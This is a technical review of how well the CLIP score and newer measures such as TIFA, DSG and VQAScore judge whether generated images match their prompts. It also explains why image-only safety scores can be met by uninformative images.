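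They tested two CLIP versions on four datasets, and the link between margin and error became stronger in seven of the eight cases. On Flickr8K-Expert with ViT-B/32, the correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.13, which is still very weak. The highest correlation was 0.70, on another dataset with a larger CLIP version. Agreement with human rankings dropped slightly. The method could help testers decide which scores to check by hand, but they tested it on captions, so the margins may not carry over to generated images.

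### When is a small difference real?

The floor-and-ceiling formula magnifies chance differences along with real ones, so a comparison between two models needs error bars. The spread that Neece and colleagues measured shows how wide these might be. If single images have a standard deviation of 0.040 and each model draws 1,000 images from its own random selection of prompts, the 95% margin on the difference between the two averages is

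$$1.96 \times 0.040 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{1000}} \approx 0.0035$$

With a usable range of 0.16, that is about 2 percentage points. A fall of 0.02 is clearly real by this standard.

Testers can narrow the margin of error without generating more images by giving both models the same prompts and seeds. Some prompts score higher than others whichever model is used, and a lightly modified model that starts from the same noise often produces nearly the same composition. Subtracting one model's score from the other's for each prompt removes this shared variation. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.8, the margin for 1,000 prompts shrinks from 0.0035 to 0.0016. Pairing helps less when the safety measure changes the whole image. With commercial services that don't let users set the seed, testers can match only the prompts.

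The error bars also have to reflect the right kind of variation. Vysotskyi and colleagues average the CLIP score over 30,000 prompts and compute its standard deviation across random seeds. This shows how much the average would change if the same prompts were run again, but not how much it would change with different prompts. To estimate the variation from different prompts, testers can repeatedly draw random samples of prompts from their results and recompute the difference each time. If they generated several images per prompt, they should keep those images together in each sample, because treating them as independent would make the error bars too narrow.

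A safety measure may make images less relevant to their prompts even when a test detects no difference, because the test may have been too small. On the CoPro prompts, the base model scored 0.298 and Safe Latent Diffusion scored 0.297, a difference of 0.001. With the same spread and no pairing, it would take about 12,000 images from each model to reduce the margin of error to 0.001.

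## Which departures from the prompt does the CLIP score miss?

Generating more images makes the average score more precise, but it doesn't reveal mistakes that leave the score unchanged. For *T2I-CompBench*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2023) paid people to rate how well images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 matched their prompts. The average rating was 1.9 out of 5 for prompts about position, such as "a girl on the left of a horse", and 4.8 for prompts about actions, such as "a woman is holding a yoga mat". The CLIP scores were 0.314 for position and 0.308 for actions, so the images that people rated much lower scored slightly higher. Some kinds of prompt score higher than others regardless of the image, which makes the comparison imperfect, but such a large difference in quality should still have affected the scores noticeably.

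The usual explanation is that CLIP treats a prompt largely as a bag of words. Its text vector reflects which words appear, but much less of how they fit together. In the extreme case, the text encoder would simply add up one vector $w_k$ for each word. Its product with the image vector $v$ would then be

$$v \cdot c = \sum_k v \cdot w_k$$

This sum does not depend on word order, so "a red book and a yellow vase" and "a yellow book and a red vase" would get identical scores with every image. CLIP's real text encoder is less crude, but the simple model predicts most of the failures below.

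### Colours, relations and word order

If the prompt is "a red book and a yellow vase", a picture of a yellow book and a red vase contains everything the prompt mentions, so it can easily score as well as a correct picture. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested this kind of error on photographs. Each of 28,748 test cases had a correct caption, such as "the crouched cat and the open door", and one with the descriptions swapped, such as "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP gave the correct caption the higher score 62% of the time, where guessing would get 50%.

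The CLIP score can also miss a reversed relation. A picture of a tree behind a dog may score well for "the dog is behind the tree". In another 23,937 cases, the wrong caption swapped the two things in a relation, and CLIP chose the right caption 63% of the time. For spatial relations such as "behind", its average accuracy was only 56%.

The researchers also gave CLIP photographs, each with its original caption and four versions of that caption with the words shuffled. CLIP picked the original for 46% of COCO captions, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. It therefore makes some use of word order, but it still preferred a scrambled caption more than half the time.

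*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is a harder test in which the image changes along with the caption. Four experts wrote 400 pairs of captions that use the same words in a different order, and found a photograph for each caption. One pair contrasts a tree in a shopping cart with a shopping cart in a tree. The model scores all four combinations of photograph and caption. It passes the text test if each photograph scores higher with its own caption than with the other one, and the image test if each caption scores higher with its own photograph. It passes the group test if it passes both.

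| Test | People | Guessing | CLIP (ViT-B/32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 89.5% | 25% | 30.8% |
| Image | 88.5% | 25% | 10.5% |
| Group | 85.5% | 16.7% | 8.0% |

The image test is the most relevant to image generators because it keeps the prompt fixed and varies the picture. CLIP did worse on it than random scores, which would pass one time in four. If word order barely affects CLIP's score, the same photograph will usually score higher with both captions, so CLIP fails even though it doesn't prefer wrong pictures.

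Some Winoground pairs are hard for other reasons. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) reports that 19.5% of the pairs require complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text, and *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds that small or out-of-focus objects can cause failures. These problems don't account for the result, because even if CLIP failed every pair that needs complex reasoning or has unusual text, it would have passed only about 12% of the rest, which is still below chance.

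Newer models do somewhat better but don't solve the problem. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) tested 22 models that compare images and texts as CLIP does. The best on Winoground, a version of Google's SigLIP 2, passed the group test 15.2% of the time.

Delisle and Perona also made a new test, because Winoground's paired photographs usually differ in many ways besides the one that matters. They started with 80 generated scenes and had an image model change one thing at a time, which gave 1,776 edited images. On average, only 8% of the pixels changed. The best group score was 13.9%, again from SigLIP 2, and ViT-B/32 got 4.4%. The results depend heavily on what changed:

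| Change to the image and caption | CLIP (ViT-B/32) | Best of 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| One object's colour | 20.4% | 52.4% |
| Two objects' colours swapped | 2.2% | 18.6% |
| Number of objects | 1.7% | 5.3% |
| Whether an object is present | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| One object's position | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Two objects' positions swapped | 0.0% | 1.0% |

These are group scores, so guessing would again give 16.7%. The models can often detect that a tin has changed from red to blue, because the two captions contain different words. When two objects swap colours, both captions contain the same words, and nearly all the models fail.

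A fixed preference for one caption or one image would be enough to produce the very low scores on swapped colours, from which Delisle and Perona conclude that the models systematically prefer the wrong arrangement. Their own results on an older test show such a preference. When ViT-B/32 had to choose between "left of" and "right of", it chose "left of" almost regardless of the picture, so it was correct for 91% of the photographs where the answer was "left of" and for 11% of those where it was "right of".

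### Counts, negation and long prompts

For the prompt "two red bicycles", a picture of three red bicycles is wrong but may score just as well. The table shows how rarely the models detect a change in number. Counting is even harder when a prompt contains several numbers. One Winoground pair contrasts three people and two windows with two people and three windows, and a bag of words can't show which number belongs to which noun.

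The score can also miss a departure because CLIP can give an image and its edited version nearly the same vector. In CompoSET, the average cosine between the two vectors was 0.986, compared with 0.609 for two unrelated scenes. Images with such similar vectors tend to get similar scores against a prompt.

Negation could be worse, because the wrong picture may score higher than the right one. For the prompt "a street with no cars", the bag-of-words model implies that the word "cars" raises the score of any picture with cars in it, while "no" only adds one more term to the sum. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2026) lists negation among the known weaknesses of CLIP's text encoder. The closest test in CompoSET is whether an object is present, which even the best model got right only 2.9% of the time. But those scenes contain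 about 20 objects each, so part of the difficulty is noticing that one is missing.

In a long prompt, each detail counts for less. Suppose a prompt describes a terracotta pot on a cart in a sculpture garden and then mentions a red metal tin. A picture that gets everything right except for a blue tin will lose very little. If the prompt has $n$ words with unrelated vectors of equal length, the bag-of-words model gives each word a contribution to the cosine of

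$$\frac{v \cdot w_k}{\lVert c \rVert} \approx \frac{v \cdot w_k}{\sqrt{n}\,\lVert w_k \rVert}$$

where $v$ has length one. Going from 4 words to 25 therefore cuts the effect of any one word by a factor of 2.5.

CompoSET tested models on captions of about 4, 7 and 25 tokens that all contained the same changed phrase. Most models' group scores fell by two or three points between the shortest captions and the longest, and the best version of SigLIP 2 fell from 14.6% to 12.4%. All the captions fit within CLIP's 77-token limit, so the drop can't be due to captions being cut off.

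Kreiss and colleagues added a sentence to the end of image descriptions from Wikipedia. A language model wrote the sentence without seeing the image, so the score should have fallen. On a test set of about 40 descriptions, a variant of CLIPScore that also uses the surrounding article fell only 66% of the time. The score might therefore often fail to penalize an image generator that ignored the last sentence of its prompt. Neither experiment moved the same detail from the end of a prompt to the beginning, so it isn't clear that, within the 77-token limit, the score misses late details more often than early ones.

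### Why training doesn't teach word order

CLIP's training rarely requires it to use word order. For a photograph of a horse eating grass, it has to score the right caption above 32,767 others about kitchens, football matches, shoes and so on. A caption about grass eating a horse is very unlikely to be among them, so recognising the words "horse" and "grass" is usually enough.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words in the captions of two standard photograph collections, then tested how well CLIP and three similar models matched captions and images. Most of the models did only slightly worse than with the original captions. The same was true when the researchers left the captions alone but cut each photograph into nine pieces and rearranged them. A model can therefore do very well at the task CLIP was trained on while ignoring how words and parts of images are arranged, so that training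 does little to teach a model about arrangement.

NegCLIP reduces these errors by making the training task harder. It is a version of ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on batches that included very similar images and wrong captions made by swapping words in the right ones. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 63% to 81% on relations and from 62% to 71% on attributes. NegCLIP also picked the original COCO caption over the shuffled ones 86% of the time, up from 46% before fine-tuning.

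### The encoders know more than the score shows

CLIP's failure to match colours to objects could be because its encoders discard the information, or because they keep it in a form that cosine similarity doesn't reflect. Koishigarina and colleagues tested this with three sets of computer-generated scenes, each showing two objects, such as a blue cylinder and a red cube. When CLIP chose between the right caption and one with the colours swapped, it was correct 58%, 53% and 50% of the time on the three sets.

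The researchers then looked at the image and text vectors separately. For each type of object, they trained a linear classifier to predict its colour or other attribute from the vector alone, and tested it on combinations it had not seen in training. The classifiers were 95% to 99% accurate on image vectors and 99% to 100% on text vectors.

Random guessing, which would be right 12% or 25% of the time depending on the dataset, is too low a baseline, because a classifier that knew which two colours were present, but not which object had which, could be right half the time. The researchers therefore trained encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects. Classifiers using those encoders' vectors were 66% accurate for images and 85% for text, compared with 96% and 100% for CLIP on the simplest scenes. CLIP's vectors clearly contain more than a list of words, although for text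 the margin is smaller than the comparison with guessing suggests.

The information in image vectors becomes weaker as scenes contain more objects. Accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many, while accuracy for text stayed above 80%. In another experiment, every picture contained green spheres and red cubes, and half also contained one red sphere. A classifier using only the image vectors detected the red sphere with over 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects, but comparing the same vectors with captions worked no better than guessing.

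The two encoders seem to store the links between colours and objects in different directions. In the simplest scenes, the cosine between the weights of the image classifiers and those of the text classifiers was only 0.20. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore trained a matrix $A$ that adjusts the text vector before the comparison:

$$\text{score} = v \cdot A c$$

CLIP stays unchanged. The matrix starts as the identity, which has no effect, and training adjusts it so that correct captions score higher than swapped ones. Accuracy on the three sets of scenes rose from 58% to 95%, from 53% to 97%, and from 50% to 94%. In the simplest scenes, the cosine between the classifiers' weights rose from 0.20 to 0.75. In principle, a tester could fix much of the score with one extra multiplication per prompt and reuse any image vectors already computed.

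The gains were smaller on real photographs. With a matrix trained on COCO, accuracy on the 2022 bag-of-words tests rose from 63% to 82% for relations but only from 63% to 69% for attributes. The adjusted model was also slightly worse at recognising single objects, which the ordinary score does well. The study did not cover negation. The adjusted scores would also need a new floor and ceiling.

It is also unclear whether the repair would help with generated images, because training used altered captions rather than altered pictures. NegCLIP, which was trained mainly on altered captions, scored 7.0% on CompoSET, compared with 4.4% for the ViT-B/32 model it started from. Both scores are far below chance. Delisle and Perona take NegCLIP's result as evidence that such training doesn't carry over to altered images, which is a little too strong because the score did improve. On swapped colours,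 NegCLIP scored 3.2%.

A good result on one benchmark is weak evidence that a model has been repaired. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) finds that models tend to excel on one test of word combinations and do considerably worse on others. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* points out that many repaired models train on COCO, which also supplies the pictures and captions for SugarCrepe, a popular test of this kind. Training on more detailed captions may work better. DreamLIP, which was trained this way, was the only model to beat chance on CompoSET's swapped colours, scoring 18.6%, and its overall score hardly changed with caption length.

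### Scores that are too high

The CLIP score can also reward features that have little to do with relevance, such as writing in the image. Many web captions repeat words visible in the picture, so CLIP learned to recognize text in images. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Similarly, a poster bearing the words "two red bicycles", but showing no bicycles, might get a good score for that prompt. Testers can measure the effect by putting their prompts in black letters on a white background and scoring these images with the CLIP version they use.

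CLIP scores also become inflated when developers use CLIP both to improve a generator and to grade it, as with CLIP guidance. Huang and colleagues did something similar when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on the best of its own images. They chose and weighted those images using the same automatic measures they later used to grade the model. For action prompts, that measure was the CLIP score, which rose from 0.313 to 0.319 after fine-tuning, but the average human rating rose only from 4.91 to 4.93 out of 5.

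Huang and colleagues recognised that this could bias the results, so they trained another version using different measures to choose images. Its CLIP score on action prompts also rose, to 0.316, while its human rating fell to 4.77. The fall may be due to chance, because the ratings were already near the maximum and came from only 50 images per model. But there is no sign in either version that the higher CLIP scores reflected better images.

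Filtering can have the same effect without any training. Suppose a service generates four images for each prompt and returns the one with the highest CLIP score. If the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, the chosen image will score about 0.02 higher on average than a randomly chosen one, whether or not people would consider it a better match. That increase could hide a drop as large as the one Safe Latent Diffusion caused on COCO captions. Stronger optimization can raise the score much more, as with the meaningless image that scored higher than the *Mona Lisa* when both were compared with the painting's title.

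Long prompts expose the clearest blind spot that the CLIP score shares with early versions of Stable Diffusion, which also use a CLIP text encoder. When a prompt exceeds 77 tokens, the generator normally drops the same final words as the score does, so the score doesn't fall if the image lacks details from the end of the prompt.

The CLIP score is poor at detecting mixed-up colours and relations, whatever causes them. The text encoder's role in causing them is less certain. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspect that it makes generators worse at relations, and note that Google's Imagen, which uses a language model to read prompts, does better on tests of this kind. But Koishigarina and colleagues found that CLIP's text vectors do record which colour goes with which object. Huang and colleagues' experiments with Stable Diffusion 2 also suggest that much of the problem with colours lies outside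 the text encoder. They scored colour accuracy by asking a vision-language model about each object in turn. Fine-tuning only the text encoder raised the score from 0.51 to 0.55, while fine-tuning only the denoising network raised it to 0.62.

### What the score detects reliably

The CLIP score is much better at detecting when the main subject is missing. When Kreiss and colleagues paired images with descriptions of other images, their CLIP-based score fell for every description in the test set, and the original CLIPScore did about as well on this check. The score also fell every time they pasted a conspicuous object, such as a golden crown, into a picture whose description didn't mention it. Replacing a description's colours, clothing or ages with wrong ones lowered the score 89% of the time.

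The CLIP score detects a mismatch less reliably when the wrong picture shows a similar scene, as with the reports of injuries at road construction sites, or when the missing object is a small part of the picture. In CompoSET's crowded scenes, most models failed when one object was replaced with another. ViT-B/32 passed 5.9% of those tests and the best model passed 29.7%. Leaving out the dog will usually lower the score for "a dog on a beach", but may not for "a busy market with a dog in the corner".

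## How well does the CLIP score agree with people, and do newer measures do better?

The CLIP score agrees only weakly with people about how well generated images match their prompts. Most newer measures agree with people better, but the best one depends on the kind of prompt.

### How researchers test a measure

To compare automatic scores with human judgment, *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used five image models to generate an image for each of the same 160 prompts. Two people rated each of the 800 images from 1 to 5 for how well it matched its prompt. They were instructed to ignore image quality and, if an object was missing, to count its colour and other details as missing too.

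The researchers then compared the ratings with each measure's scores using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. If there are $n$ images without ties, and $d_i$ is the difference between image $i$'s two ranks, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose people rank five pictures 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a measure ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four pictures are off by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the rank correlation is 0.8. On the 800 real images, the CLIP score's correlation with people's rankings was 0.33.

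Other tests check how often a measure gives the better of two images the higher score. Lin, Pathak and colleagues ran such a test in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), using images from DrawBench, a set of demanding prompts. CLIP scored an image that people considered a match above one they considered a mismatch only 49% of the time, no better than chance.

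People don't always agree with each other either. The two raters in the TIFA study had an agreement of 0.67, where 1 is perfect, and Zhang and Wan cite earlier work in which the design of the rating task changed the results. A measure's correlation with human ratings can therefore be well below 1 even if the measure isn't flawed.

### Measures that ask questions

TIFA scores an image by asking questions about it instead of comparing two vectors. A language model picks out the elements of the prompt and writes two questions about each, one whose expected answer is "yes" and one whose expected answer is the element itself. A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and TIFA drops any question on which the two models disagree. A vision-language model, which takes an image and a text and replies in words, then answers the remaining questions from the image. The score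 is the share of its answers that match the expected ones.

For the prompt "three yellow birds on a red car", a picture of three red birds on a yellow car will probably get about as high a CLIP score as a correct picture, because it contains the same objects and colours.

TIFA would split the prompt into "three", "yellow", "birds", "on", "red" and "car" and ask two questions about each, which gives twelve if none are dropped. For "three", the questions might be "are there three birds?" and "how many birds are there?" The swapped colours produce four wrong answers. The table assumes the vision-language model makes no mistakes, and the CLIP scores in the table are invented to show the likely pattern.

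| Picture | CLIP score | Right answers | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three yellow birds on a red car | 0.31 | 12 of 12 | 1.00 |
| Two yellow birds on a red car | 0.31 | 10 of 12 | 0.83 |
| Three red birds on a yellow car | 0.31 | 8 of 12 | 0.67 |
| A red car with no birds | 0.25 | 4 of 12 | 0.33 |

The wrong answers also show what is wrong with the picture, which a cosine can't do.

The score in the last row depends on the model not giving a colour to birds that aren't there. If it answers that the birds are yellow, the score rises to 0.50. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that vision-language models often make this mistake. The paper's measure, DSG, makes some questions depend on the answers to others. If the model answers that there are no birds, DSG skips the questions about their colour, number and position. With one question per fact and skipped questions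 counted as failures, the image of the car without birds would score 2 out of 6.

VQAScore, which Lin and colleagues introduced, needs only one question. It puts the whole prompt into a template and takes the probability that the model's answer is "yes":

$$\text{VQAScore} = P(\text{``Yes''} \mid \text{image, ``Does this figure show \{prompt\}?''})$$

Unlike CLIP, the model processes the picture and the prompt together, so the prompt can affect which features it extracts from the picture. However, the score doesn't show which part of the prompt the picture fails to match.

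### Measures trained on human choices

ImageReward, PickScore and HPS (Human Preference Score) work more like CLIP. Their developers collected large numbers of human judgments about generated images and trained an existing image-text model to reproduce those judgments. According to *ImageDoctor* (2025), PickScore started from CLIP and ImageReward from a similar model called BLIP. HPS also started from CLIP.

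These measures learn from people's judgments, and *TerraVis* (2026) describes them as capturing overall quality and preference as well as the match to the prompt. An ImageReward score may therefore fall if a safety method makes images duller, even if they match the prompt just as well as before.

Training on preferences doesn't reliably improve judgments of relevance. Lin and colleagues took the test data from Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore, removed unreliable labels and sexual content, and kept 100 pairs of images. VQAScore chose the better image in 84 pairs, the CLIP score in 76, ImageReward in 75, PickScore in 70 and the second version of HPS in 69. With only 100 pairs, most of these differences could be chance, but the result gives no reason to prefer PickScore or HPS to the CLIP score for measuring relevance.

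### Results by kind of prompt

The broadest comparison comes from Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*. They tested 12 measures on 2,400 images with existing human ratings, covering eight kinds of prompt. The images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and methods built on such models. These are the Spearman correlations for the CLIP score and its main rivals:

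| Kind of prompt | CLIP score | TIFA | DSG | VQAScore | ImageReward | PickScore | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Shape | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Texture | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Position (left, above) | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Position in depth | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
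| Other relations | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Number | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Complex | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

No measure is best in every row, and six lead in at least one. These include DA Score, a question-answering metric that is not in the table but reached 0.77 on colour. VQAScore has the highest average across the eight kinds, at 0.53, followed by ImageReward at 0.51. The CLIP score averages 0.34 and never comes first.

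The CLIP score does worst on number, as expected from its weakness at counting. But it beats TIFA on texture and on all three kinds of relation, so a question-answering metric like TIFA is not automatically an improvement. The CLIP score also beats PickScore on everything except number.

With about 300 images per kind of prompt, each correlation in the table has a margin of error of roughly 0.1. Small gaps between measures therefore mean little, and five measures are nearly tied on the number prompts.

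Kasaei and colleagues also tried to predict the human ratings from all 12 measures together. The CLIP score got a positive weight only for relations such as "holding", and a zero or negative weight for the other seven kinds of prompt. The CLIP score seems to add little information about most errors once the other scores are available.

### Where the CLIP score holds up

The CLIP score does better when all the images being compared have the same prompt. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024) collected 165 prompts, each with 4 to 76 images sorted by number of errors. For "a Christmas tree with lights and a teddy bear", one group of images lacks the bear. The researchers then checked whether each measure's scores fell as the errors increased.

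The CLIP score reached 71.4 on a scale where 100 is a perfect ordering. The study tested TIFA and DSG with seven vision-language models each, and their best versions reached 77.9 and 79.6, respectively. On the images with errors that image models had made on their own, rather than errors the researchers had planned, the CLIP score reached 69.3, and only 4 of the 14 versions of TIFA and DSG beat it. The study didn't include VQAScore.

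This is probably because some prompts get higher CLIP scores than others whatever the picture shows. That makes the score agree less with people when a test pools many prompts, as most tests against human ratings do, but not when it compares images for a single prompt. Style can have a similar effect. Cho and colleagues report that a score of 0.3 is rather low for a realistic image but high for pixel art. Comparing a safer model with its base model on the same prompts avoids the prompt problem, and it also avoids the style problem if the safety measure doesn't change the style.

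Saxon and colleagues also tested how clearly each measure separates images with different errors. The CLIP score got 90.7 out of 100, ahead of TIFA's best result of 85.0. This is weaker evidence for the CLIP score than it looks, because the test counts any difference between two groups of scores, even one in the wrong direction, and some groups contain very few images. The CLIP score can take any value, so it will separate small groups by chance more often than TIFA, which is based on a handful of questions and often produces ties.

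### Current vision-language models as judges

Question-answering metrics have improved because the models that answer the questions have improved. In *DEPICT*, Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026) ran several of these metrics with Qwen3.5-27B, an open vision-language model, and compared them on three collections of rated images. The largest, GenAI-Bench, has 9,600 images made from 1,600 prompts. The last column shows how often each measure picked the correct caption out of four for a photograph, in a test that includes many captions such as "a kitchen with no people". Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

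| Measure | GenAI-Bench | TIFA's images | RichHF | Negation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.06 | not given |
| PickScore | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.39 | not given |
| ImageReward | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.28 | not given |
| DSG | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 35% |
| Soft-TIFA | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 19% |
| VQAScore | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 85% |
| DEPICT | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 87% |

Soft-TIFA is a version of TIFA that averages the probabilities of the expected answers instead of counting correct answers. Ramos and colleagues copied the first three rows from earlier papers and ran the rest themselves. DEPICT is their own measure, so its narrow lead over VQAScore deserves some caution. The gap between VQAScore and the CLIP score is far too large to explain that way.

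VQAScore has also clearly improved on Winoground, the test of reordered captions on which CLIP did worse than chance. It passed 46% of the full tests with its original model and 75.5% with Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 85.5% for people.

The poor results on negation come from the way DSG and Soft-TIFA mark answers. Both expect "yes" to every question. For "a street with no cars", the software may ask "are there cars?", and a correct picture then loses marks because the answer is "no". DEPICT asks each question twice, once about the picture and once about the prompt, and rewards agreement:

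$$a = p_v\,p_t + \bar{p}_v\,\bar{p}_t$$

$p_v$ and $p_t$ are the probabilities of "yes" from the picture and from the prompt, and $\bar{p}_v$ and $\bar{p}_t$ are the probabilities of "no". Suppose a picture of an empty street gives $p_v = 0.05$ and the prompt gives $p_t = 0.02$, with the remaining probability on "no" in each case. Soft-TIFA would give the picture 0.05 on this question, while the agreement rule gives it 0.93. With no other changes, this rule and a weighting that gives less weight to questions the prompt doesn't settle raised accuracy on the negation test from 19% to 88%. DEPICT averages the result with VQAScore.

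Some researchers ask a vision-language model for a rating. *LogicVal* (2026) has GPT-4o rate the match from 1 to 5 using fixed criteria. *Blending Concepts* (2026), which tests visual metaphors, compared two newer judges, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4, with five trained people on 200 images. Both judges agreed with people over 83% of the time on what the picture was about and what it meant, but less often on how it combined the two halves of the metaphor. They also ranked the top five image models in the same order.

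Long prompts widen the gap between the CLIP score and the better measures. In *TIT-Score* (2025), neither the CLIP score nor PickScore was reliably better than chance at choosing between images made from long prompts. Among the models tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image ranked second according to people, third by VQAScore and ninth by the CLIP score.

Like the CLIP score, VQAScore agrees poorly with people on prompts that require knowledge of the world. *KnowVis* (2026) compared both measures with human answers to questions about such images in three fields of knowledge, and no correlation was higher than 0.25. A prompt may ask for the result of a scientific process without naming what should appear, and a general question about whether the image matches the prompt gives the judging model little information about what to look for.

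### What can go wrong with the newer measures

A question-answering metric can fail because the questions it generates from the prompt are flawed. Cho and colleagues had experts check TIFA's questions for 30 prompts and found that only 65% were unique, so some parts of a prompt counted more than once. DSG raised that to 97.5%, but its questions can be ambiguous when a prompt describes two people doing different things. For "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", Lin and colleagues found that DSG generates the question "is the someone happy?", which doesn't specify which person.

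The vision-language model that answers the questions also makes mistakes. In the TIFA study, the best model matched people's answers on 84.5% of the questions. One popular open model of the time was strongly biased towards agreement. Lin and colleagues report that it answered "yes" to 80% of the Winoground questions whose right answer was "no".

Kasaei and colleagues found that question-answering scores also tend to bunch near the top of the scale. This can make two good models hard to tell apart, a similar problem to the one with CLIP scores that bunch in the middle.

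Judges can become outdated as image models improve. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) re-examined GenEval, a benchmark that finds objects with a detector and uses CLIP to check their colours, in *GenEval 2*, and collected over 23,000 human judgments of images from eight models. GenEval's results were within about 3 percentage points of people's for two older versions of Stable Diffusion, but 17.7 points lower than people's for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. VQAScore also agreed less well with people about image models released after its judge, though the problem was milder. Soft-TIFA's agreement fell less, perhaps because simple questions are easier to answer about unfamiliar kinds of images.

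Replacing the judge helps with this, but it changes the scores, and a newer judge isn't always better. Ramos and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B agreed with people less well than Qwen3.5-27B for nearly every measure. A VQAScore reported without naming the judge is therefore as hard to interpret as a CLIP score reported without the CLIP version.

### Reasons to keep the CLIP score

Speed used to be a strong argument for the CLIP score, which needs only one pass through each of two fairly small encoders. In 2023, TIFA took 1.6 seconds per image, or about four and a half hours for 10,000 COCO images. Saxon and colleagues concluded that the CLIP score offered one of the best trade-offs between accuracy and the computation required. But Ramos and colleagues measured 0.1 seconds per image for VQAScore on a current data-centre chip, or about 17 minutes for 10,000 images. That is fast enough for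 an ordinary safety evaluation. Speed still matters for filtering billions of web images or scoring every picture during training.

Repeatability is a better argument for the CLIP score, at least against commercial judges. Anyone can download the CLIP models from 2021 and get the same score for the same image and prompt, if the settings match. Kamath and colleagues warn that GPT-4o is closed and keeps changing, and that its owner could withdraw it. VQAScore with an open judge doesn't have these problems.

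A measure that gives the same images the same score each time can still rank models inconsistently. When Zhang and Wan changed the random seed, DSG and the CLIP score each swapped two models in the ranking, while VQAScore kept all four in the same order. An invisible change in brightness moved VQAScore by 0.004 on average, much less than the gap of 0.15 between its best and worst models. The same change moved the CLIP score by 0.007 on average, more than the gap of 0.006 between its best and worst models. The study had no human ratings, so it doesn't show whether VQAScore's ranking is right.

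The strongest reason to report the CLIP score alongside a newer measure is to allow comparison with earlier results. Safety papers have used it since 2022, often on COCO captions, and a tester can't compute VQAScore for an older model unless its images or weights are still available. The CLIP score also takes little compute and usually catches images that have lost their main subject.

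## Why can a safety score be satisfied by an uninformative image?

The model that returns a black square for every prompt is an extreme case of a wider problem. Its pictures are uninformative images, which carry little or nothing of their prompts. Random noise and stock scenes, such as a meadow, are other examples. The argument that such images can satisfy a safety score runs as follows:

1. The safety score depends only on the images.
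2. At least one image passes the safety classifier.
3. A model that returns this image for every prompt therefore gets the highest possible score.
4. That model is useless.
5. So a top safety score doesn't separate a good safety measure from a broken image generator.

### How well the argument holds up

Most published safety scores depend only on the images. In *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2023) use Q16 and NudeNet, neither of which receives the prompt. In *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization*, Peng, Tang and colleagues (2024) asked four vision-language models whether each image suggested anything on a list of harms, but didn't show them the prompt. The safety reward in *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (2025) compares the image with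 a text, but that text is also a fixed list of harms. The reward is one minus the CLIP score, so an image of a meadow scores well whatever the user asked for.

Blank or noisy images will probably pass NudeNet, but Q16 was trained on photographs, and its response to damaged images is harder to predict. Peng and colleagues tested two concept-removal methods, SalUn and UCE, on 331 of the most difficult I2P prompts, keeping the safest of ten images for each prompt. Q16 flagged 72% of SalUn's images and 80% of UCE's, compared with 43% for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5. The CLIP scores were 0.139 for SalUn and 0.206 for UCE, compared with 0.273 for the base model, so SalUn's images matched their prompts about as well as noise would. The vision-language models flagged only 22% of SalUn's images and 25% of UCE's, fewer than the base model's 31%, so Q16 may have been reacting to distortion rather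 than to harmful content.

The argument still holds, because it needs only one image that passes, and any usable classifier passes some images. A developer could probably find one by trying a few photographs of meadows. If the test uses two classifiers, the image has to pass both, which is not much harder.

If a classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, it will never flag a model that keeps returning one picture the classifier accepts. Worst-case measures don't help either. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) estimates the largest share of inappropriate images a user should expect in a batch of 25 prompts. That share is zero for a model that only draws meadows.

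A model that produces uninformative images can get a good safety score, but it is useless to someone who wants two red bicycles. A poor safety score still indicates that unwanted content is getting through or that the classifier is flagging safe images.

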